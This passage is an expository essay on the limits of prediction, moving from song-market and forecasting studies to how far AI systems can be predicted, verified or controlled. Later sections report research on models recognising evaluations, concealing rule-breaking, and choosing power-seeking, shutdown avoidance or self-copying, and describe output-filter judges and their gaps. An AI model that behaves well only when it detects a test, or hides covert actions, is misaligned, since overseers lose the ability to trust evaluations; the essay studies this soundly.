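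The success of a song varied more between worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently, and it varied most when the songs were ranked. The popular songs were also further ahead of the rest. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52 Metro, which was 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

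This design provides direct evidence that the process itself limits prediction. The songs, starting conditions and populations were the same in every world, so nobody could have predicted the differences between worlds from these alone. A predictor who knew each participant's taste and order of arrival might have done better, but no record company has that information. The result seems robust, since Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a quite different group of participants.

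*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity ranking partway through. The false popularity became real for most songs, though the very best ones eventually recovered. As with the rumour about the bank, announcing that something is popular can help to make it popular.

### Reposts on Twitter

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues looked for a similar limit outside the laboratory. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before the link began to spread. Using 852 million tweets from February 2015, they fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

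Their best model had an R² of 0.42, which rose to 0.48 for tweets with complete information about the user and the link. Almost all of this came from one variable, the average number of reposts the user's earlier tweets had received. A model that used only information about the link had an R² of less than 0.05.

An earlier study of Twitter by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues illustrates the difference between calibration and accuracy. Its predictions matched the outcomes almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about 0.98, but their R² for individual links was about 0.34.

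Martin and colleagues found that adding more variables to the user's past record barely improved their predictions, and inferred that much of the remaining variation was due to chance. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the data could have lacked something important, such as what each user's followers were doing at that moment.

They therefore simulated an artificial network of seven million users, where each person who received an item passed it on with a fixed probability. By restarting an item from the same user a thousand times, they could measure how much the outcome varied. If every item was equally contagious, a forecaster who knew everything except the results of the random choices could reach an R² of at most about 0.93. If contagiousness varied between items by only 15 per cent, that maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew how contagious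 each item was. This is probably because a few of the more contagious items spread very widely, and chance has a much larger effect on them.

This shows that the process itself limits prediction in the simulated network, but the researchers built chance into the simulation. Chance could also explain the modest scores on real Twitter data, though the simulation doesn't establish that it does.

Forecasters often do much better when they can wait for early results. The number of reposts in the first hour is a good guide to the final number, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. But Martin and colleagues point out that such forecasts don't show how to make a successful film.

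### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock kept the best-known record of expert forecasts, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events. They gave more than 80,000. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

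On average, the experts in Tetlock's study did roughly as well as someone who gives every answer the same probability, and clearly worse than simple statistical models that projected past trends. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called nearly certain did not. Tetlock later stressed that the experts beat chance on questions about the next year or so, and that their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. The popular summary that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts omits this difference. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

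This record couldn't show whether the experts had reached the limit of how predictable the events were, but a later tournament suggested that some had not. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, paid teams to forecast several hundred political and economic events, most of them less than a year away. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and found that a short training course in probability, working in groups, and combining forecasts all improved accuracy.

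Each year they also picked out the most accurate 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters. About 70 per cent of these kept their status the following year, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 finding by Mellers that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

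Knowledge of social science has not been enough to produce such results. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative asked social scientists to predict measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and prejudice in the United States, month by month for a year. In May 2020, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts after seeing past data. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts in a second round.

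On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming the figure would stay the same, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the particular subject, included people from different disciplines, and used simple models based on past data. These differences suggest a problem with the average team's methods. The results can't show how much better any team could have done, and the first year of a pandemic may have been unusually hard to predict.

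### AI systems against human forecasters

AI systems improved quickly at forecasting during 2026, but whether they have overtaken the best people depends on the contest. In February, the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. Its tournament for the first months of the year had 173 AI entrants and 297 scored questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the professionals had led by a large margin in four quarterly tournaments and still beat individual AI systems in May. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* likewise placed the best AI systems in May near the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but far behind the professionals.

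In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from a different set of questions. Some are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these in May. The others come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. One AI system had now ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too, the first AI to do so. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that "parity" means no statistically detectable difference. A small difference could still exist and go undetected if there were too few questions.

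On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth places in a field of hundreds. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

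The victory is weaker evidence than a win over the best human forecasters would be. The people who enter the Cup may not be the world's best, and the Cup tests forecasts over four months, not years. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a machine that can check the news all day. *Telling the Future* compares such results to exhibition matches.

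If an AI system beats good human forecasters on the same questions, using information they could have found, then those forecasters had not reached the limit of how well the events could be predicted. Hindustan Times suggests that improving AI systems might eventually reveal how much of the future is unknowable. But if their scores stop improving, that could also be because the systems all lack the same information.

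Most of these contests also leave out what MacIntyre's managers need to predict, which is what would happen if they adopted a certain policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate answer to an "if" question may not help a manager. Suppose Dana's canteen serves hot pudding only in winter, when it also sells more soup. A forecaster could correctly predict high soup sales if hot pudding is on the menu, but serving it in July wouldn't sell more soup.

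### Predicting experiments and individual choices

Researchers can use experiments to score predictions about causes, because they randomly assign people to different treatments and compare the results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, how people of various backgrounds would respond to each treatment, and calculated the predicted effects from its answers.

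The correlation between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too large overall. GPT-4 overestimated most effects, so the R² of 0.72 that corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 applies only after its predictions are rescaled. The model was less accurate on another set of very large studies, some of which measured what people did outside a survey.

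The effects in these experiments are averages over large groups. Predicting what one person will choose is harder, and psychologists have not become steadily better at it. *Is psychological science progressing?* found no increase between 1956 and 2022 in the average share of variation that published studies explained. It argues that this is because the circumstances of human behaviour are endlessly complex and never repeat. A flat average is weak evidence for that explanation, since psychologists tend to move on to new questions once they have answered old ones.

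Results from a model called Centaur suggest that some of the limit came from the method. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a Meta language model further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. On participants left out of the training data, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. (The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the choice the person made.) Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the psychologists' models gave it about 57 per cent. Both predicted the same choices, so the older models can't have reached the limit set by the process itself.

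Critics accept that Centaur predicts well in these experiments but doubt that it works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people usually recall about seven digits, and it recalled as many as 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to choose a particular option. Centaur often still made the original participants' choices, although people who had read the new instructions would have chosen differently. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in a participant's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Its score on new participants in familiar experiments is a poor guide to how well it would predict people's choices in a changed task.

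## What can be predicted about an AI system from how it has behaved?

People trying to predict an AI system have advantages they would not have with a person. The system is a program, so its developers can copy it, ask the copies the same question a thousand times, and erase each copy's memory between questions. AI systems are therefore useful for testing how much the theoretical limits on predicting computable agents matter in practice.

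### Does undecidability make safety unpredictable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people. They concluded that nobody can guarantee to contain a machine far more intelligent than any human. The claim about programs is a case of Rice's theorem, so it doesn't settle whether any particular AI system is safe. To draw a conclusion about a single machine, they assumed that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input.

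CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, rejects this assumption. CSER argues that engineers could build a highly capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, yet we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

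Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers can prove that some programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave as intended, but only if the programs and their inputs are highly restricted. They say that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need a language that can express any computation, and would need the state of the world as its input. Their original argument still fails, because a program written in such a language can be easy to analyse. They may be right that nobody could verify such a complex machine with present methods, but that doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

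They also set a very high standard for containment: the controller must stop a program if *and only if* it would do harm. Suppose a controller stops every program that it can't prove harmless within an hour. If its definition of harm is right, it will never let a harmful program through. It will also stop many harmless ones, possibly including all the useful ones, and we can't use computability theory to work out how many.

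Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the limit more carefully: no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time all at once. The cautious controller is infallible and finishes on time, but it isn't complete. According to the paper, the limit also holds for finite hardware if the method must cover *all* finite sizes. For a machine with one fixed amount of memory, safety is decidable in principle.

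*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes from the halting problem and Gödel's theorem that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be "irreducible and unpredictable". The theorems do not support this conclusion. Like Azadi's argument about autonomy, it treats a limit on a class of programs as a property of each program in that class.

### Designs that always stop

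In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose building ones that people can check. They start with designs that always stop. A feed-forward neural network, for example, passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, so it finishes after the same number of steps whatever the input. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and look at every output.

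This makes safety decidable but not practical to decide. A 1,000-character paragraph takes up about 8,000 bits, so there are more than 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs of that length.

The fixed input length is also essential. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, but this is true only if there are finitely many inputs to check. Suppose an ordering program receives a number *n*, runs some Turing machine for *n* steps, and orders beef if the machine has stopped by then and soup if it hasn't. The program always stops. But a method for deciding whether *any* number would make it order beef would also decide whether the Turing machine ever stops, and no method can do that for every Turing machine.

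They also describe an easier method, which is to filter the outputs. A second program, the judge, examines each output before anyone acts on it. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a harmless substitute. Suppose the canteen uses a neural network to place its orders, and the judge replaces every order for beef with one for lentils. The manager can then be sure that the system will never order beef, without understanding the network or predicting its orders.

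The filter takes extra computing time, and a substitute answer may be useless to whoever asked the question. Someone also has to write the program that judges the system's outputs. A program that recognises an order for beef is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful piece of advice.

The guarantee can also fail when the system works in a loop. A language model stops if its developers limit the length of each answer. But an AI agent may run the model repeatedly, using each answer to decide what to do next, and nothing ensures that this process will end. A judge that approves each answer separately may also miss harm that several answers cause together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a certain number of steps, though this may leave a task half finished.

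Melo and colleagues give around 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a manageable limit, as opposed to 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. A checker that examined a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to get through 2<sup>80</sup> cases. They also acknowledge that a design that always stops may still be unsafe. The guarantee that it stops only makes it possible, in principle, to find out whether it is safe.

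### Two world models that fit the same behaviour

Most people who rely on an AI system have no proof about its design and must judge it by its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what they can infer from that behaviour about the system's decisions in conditions where nobody has seen it act.

They assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that determines its value from other variables and hidden random factors. The rules give a probability for every result of every decision, even under conditions that have never occurred. The system doesn't have to contain anything like this model, as long as its behaviour fits one.

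A system is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the outcomes of each decision in that environment. It is *weakly predictable* in new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would not be best under any world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

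The main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. Blood pressure affects the disease, and is on target in two of the types. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure on target. The table shows which patients recover in the original conditions, and which would recover with the second drug according to two world models.

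| Patient type | Blood pressure without second drug | Recovers without second drug | With second drug, model 1 | With second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On target | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Off target | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Off target | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | On target | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Off target | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Recovery rate** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

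Both models fit everything anyone has observed, and they agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the second drug doesn't change. They differ about the other three types, because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure is on target. An AI that wants as many patients as possible to recover will choose B in the original conditions under either model. With the second drug, it will choose B if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2, and its record doesn't show which model it has.

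### When can an observer rule out a decision?

Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change like this one. If the observer has no other information about the patients, the rule is to compare the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. The observer can rule out A if

P<sub>B</sub>(on target and recovers) > P<sub>A</sub>(on target and recovers) + P<sub>A</sub>(off target),

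where P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities observed under each treatment. The left side assumes that B would fail for everyone whose blood pressure the second drug changes, and the right side assumes that A would cure them all.

In the example, the left side is 40 per cent and the right side is 20 + 60 = 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule out A. Swapping A and B gives 20 per cent on the left and 100 per cent on the right, so the observer can't rule out B either. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients had been on target from the start, and that B had cured 80 of every 100 patients while on target and A only 30. B would then cure at least 80 per cent with the second drug and A at most 40 per cent, so the AI would certainly choose B. Because there are only two treatments, this makes the AI strongly predictable.

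The formula implies that the observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients were already on target, so the new conditions must have been common in the old ones. Observing the system in more varied conditions also helps. If the new conditions change two things at once, the observer can use records of what the AI did when only one of them changed to rule out decisions that the other records leave open.

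The observer can predict much less if nobody specifies the change. Suppose the hospital tells the AI only that something about its patients' blood pressure will be different. Bellot and colleagues proved that the observer then can't rule out any decision, however long the AI's record is, because for every decision there is a world model that fits the record and makes that decision the best. But people usually know something about a change. If the AI and the observer learn how common each blood pressure level is in the new hospital, the observer may be able to rule out decisions again.

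Some of an AI system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in familiar conditions. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair if the person it affects would have done equally well had she belonged to another group. According to Bellot and colleagues, no record of an AI's behaviour can show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or even that it believes they are close to fair.

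### Competence and optimality

The theorem assumes that the AI is competent, in the sense of being grounded, that it always chooses the best decision according to its world model, and that the observer knows what it is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in the medical example and calculated the results. Each figure in the table is the lowest estimate the AI could have, given the record, of how much better one treatment is than the other. A figure above zero would rule out the worse treatment, and −1 means that the record provides no information.

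| Assumption | B compared with A | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants patients to recover | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total | about −0.55 | about −0.88 |
| It pursues a substitute goal, which it achieves in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a goal with no known relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

The predictions get gradually weaker as the AI becomes less competent, but none can be made if its goal is unknown. Bellot and colleagues also allow for an AI that notices only differences above a certain size. The observer then needs a correspondingly larger margin before ruling anything out.

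It is unclear how well any of these assumptions fit a language model. The model may recommend a treatment because its training texts often mention that treatment, rather than because it expects more patients to recover. In new conditions, it could then make a choice that the theorem rules out. But it might also be easier to predict than the theorem suggests, just as Dana's colleagues can predict her lunch from her habits without knowing what she is trying to achieve.

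### Estimating rare outputs from small samples

Even if conditions stay the same, a system may do things in use that it never did in testing, because people use it far more than anyone can test it. Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how likely rare behaviours are to appear over the larger number of queries.

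A language model's output is partly random, so a query that it nearly always refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of this for each test query, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a larger set. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink toward zero by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 1 in 10<sup>2</sup> for 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for 100,000. A developer who only read the answers to the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful ones.

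The researchers tested the method on several Claude models made by Anthropic, where most of them work. For each of 19 dangerous substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

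These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Three times out of four, the method also correctly predicted whether any query would get such an answer more than half the time.

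Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked it two-option questions about what to do, under 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any of the instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad option the more likely one. The researchers caution that answers to such questions may not show what a model would do in a more open situation.

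The method assumes that the queries in deployment are of the same kind as those in the test, only more numerous. Someone who wants a harmful answer will change the query after each refusal, which breaks this assumption. The experiments also covered increases of at most a thousandfold, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

### Predicting success from an ability profile

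Zhou and colleagues forecast whether a system will succeed at a task it has not been given before. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they describe each task by how much it demands of various abilities, and each AI system by how much demand it can handle. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on this work, there are 18 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of social science. A language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. If a system usually succeeds at tasks rated up to 3 for logical reasoning and fails above that, it will probably fail at a new task rated 5, even if no earlier test covered the task's subject.

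This approach uses the demands of a task to connect new conditions with old ones, whereas the method of Jones and colleagues needs the conditions to stay the same. The approach can work only as well as the ratings capture what makes a task hard. An ability profile also shows what a system *can* do, not what it will do. A system that can write a convincing fraudulent letter may refuse to, and its score for verbal expression doesn't show whether it will refuse.

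### When a system recognises a test

Forecasts based on tests are unreliable if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models distinguished them much better than chance, though not as well as people did.

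An AI system can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues studied covert actions by OpenAI models, such as breaking a rule and concealing it. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. The rate of covert actions in a test may therefore underestimate the rate in real use.

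The formula from the medical example applies here too, with the variable now being whether the system is in a test instead of whether a patient's blood pressure is on target. If every record comes from a test, then outside tests the worst case for every decision is complete failure and the best case is complete success. This is the extreme case, because it allows for world models in which being in a test makes an arbitrarily large difference. Many systems may treat most tests like ordinary work, but more tests of the same kind can't show whether a particular system does.

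A system that behaves well only in tests needs just a clue that it is being tested, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat. Unlike CONTRARY, it doesn't need a copy of its predictor. Developers can remove some of these clues by building tests from real past queries, or by observing a limited release to ordinary users. Jones and colleagues recommend both methods for a different reason, which is that such queries resemble those the model will get later.

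### What access to the program adds

The observer in the medical example can only watch the AI, but a hospital that has the AI's program can run a copy. It can describe a patient who takes the second drug and see which treatment the copy recommends, without working out which world models fit the record. If the AI chooses partly at random, the hospital can repeat the test many times and count how often the copy recommends each treatment. A theorem shows that no general method can always predict a program faster than it runs, but the copy is as fast as the original, so the hospital can predict the original by running the copy first.

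Someone who can read the probabilities that a model calculates for each word can also find the chance of a rare answer by running the model over that answer once. A person who sees only the model's answers would have to ask about a hundred million times to see one that has one chance in 10<sup>8</sup>. Reading the probabilities made most of Jones and colleagues' experiments feasible.

But by running the program, the hospital learns only what the system would do with a given input, and it has to think of the inputs that matter. It can't try every possible input, and the copy may detect that an invented patient is a test. Having the program also doesn't mean the hospital understands it. The billions of numbers in a large neural network determine all its answers, but nobody can read a world model or a goal directly from them.

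When an AI agent works for a long time among other people and programs, the main difficulty in predicting its behaviour is predicting its inputs. The engineer who could predict MacIntyre's imagined computers had a copy of the whole building that housed them, but the developer of an AI agent has no copy of the internet or of the agent's users. If Dana's canteen let an AI agent negotiate with its suppliers, the manager could use a copy of the agent to find out how it would answer any given offer, but not which offers the suppliers would make.
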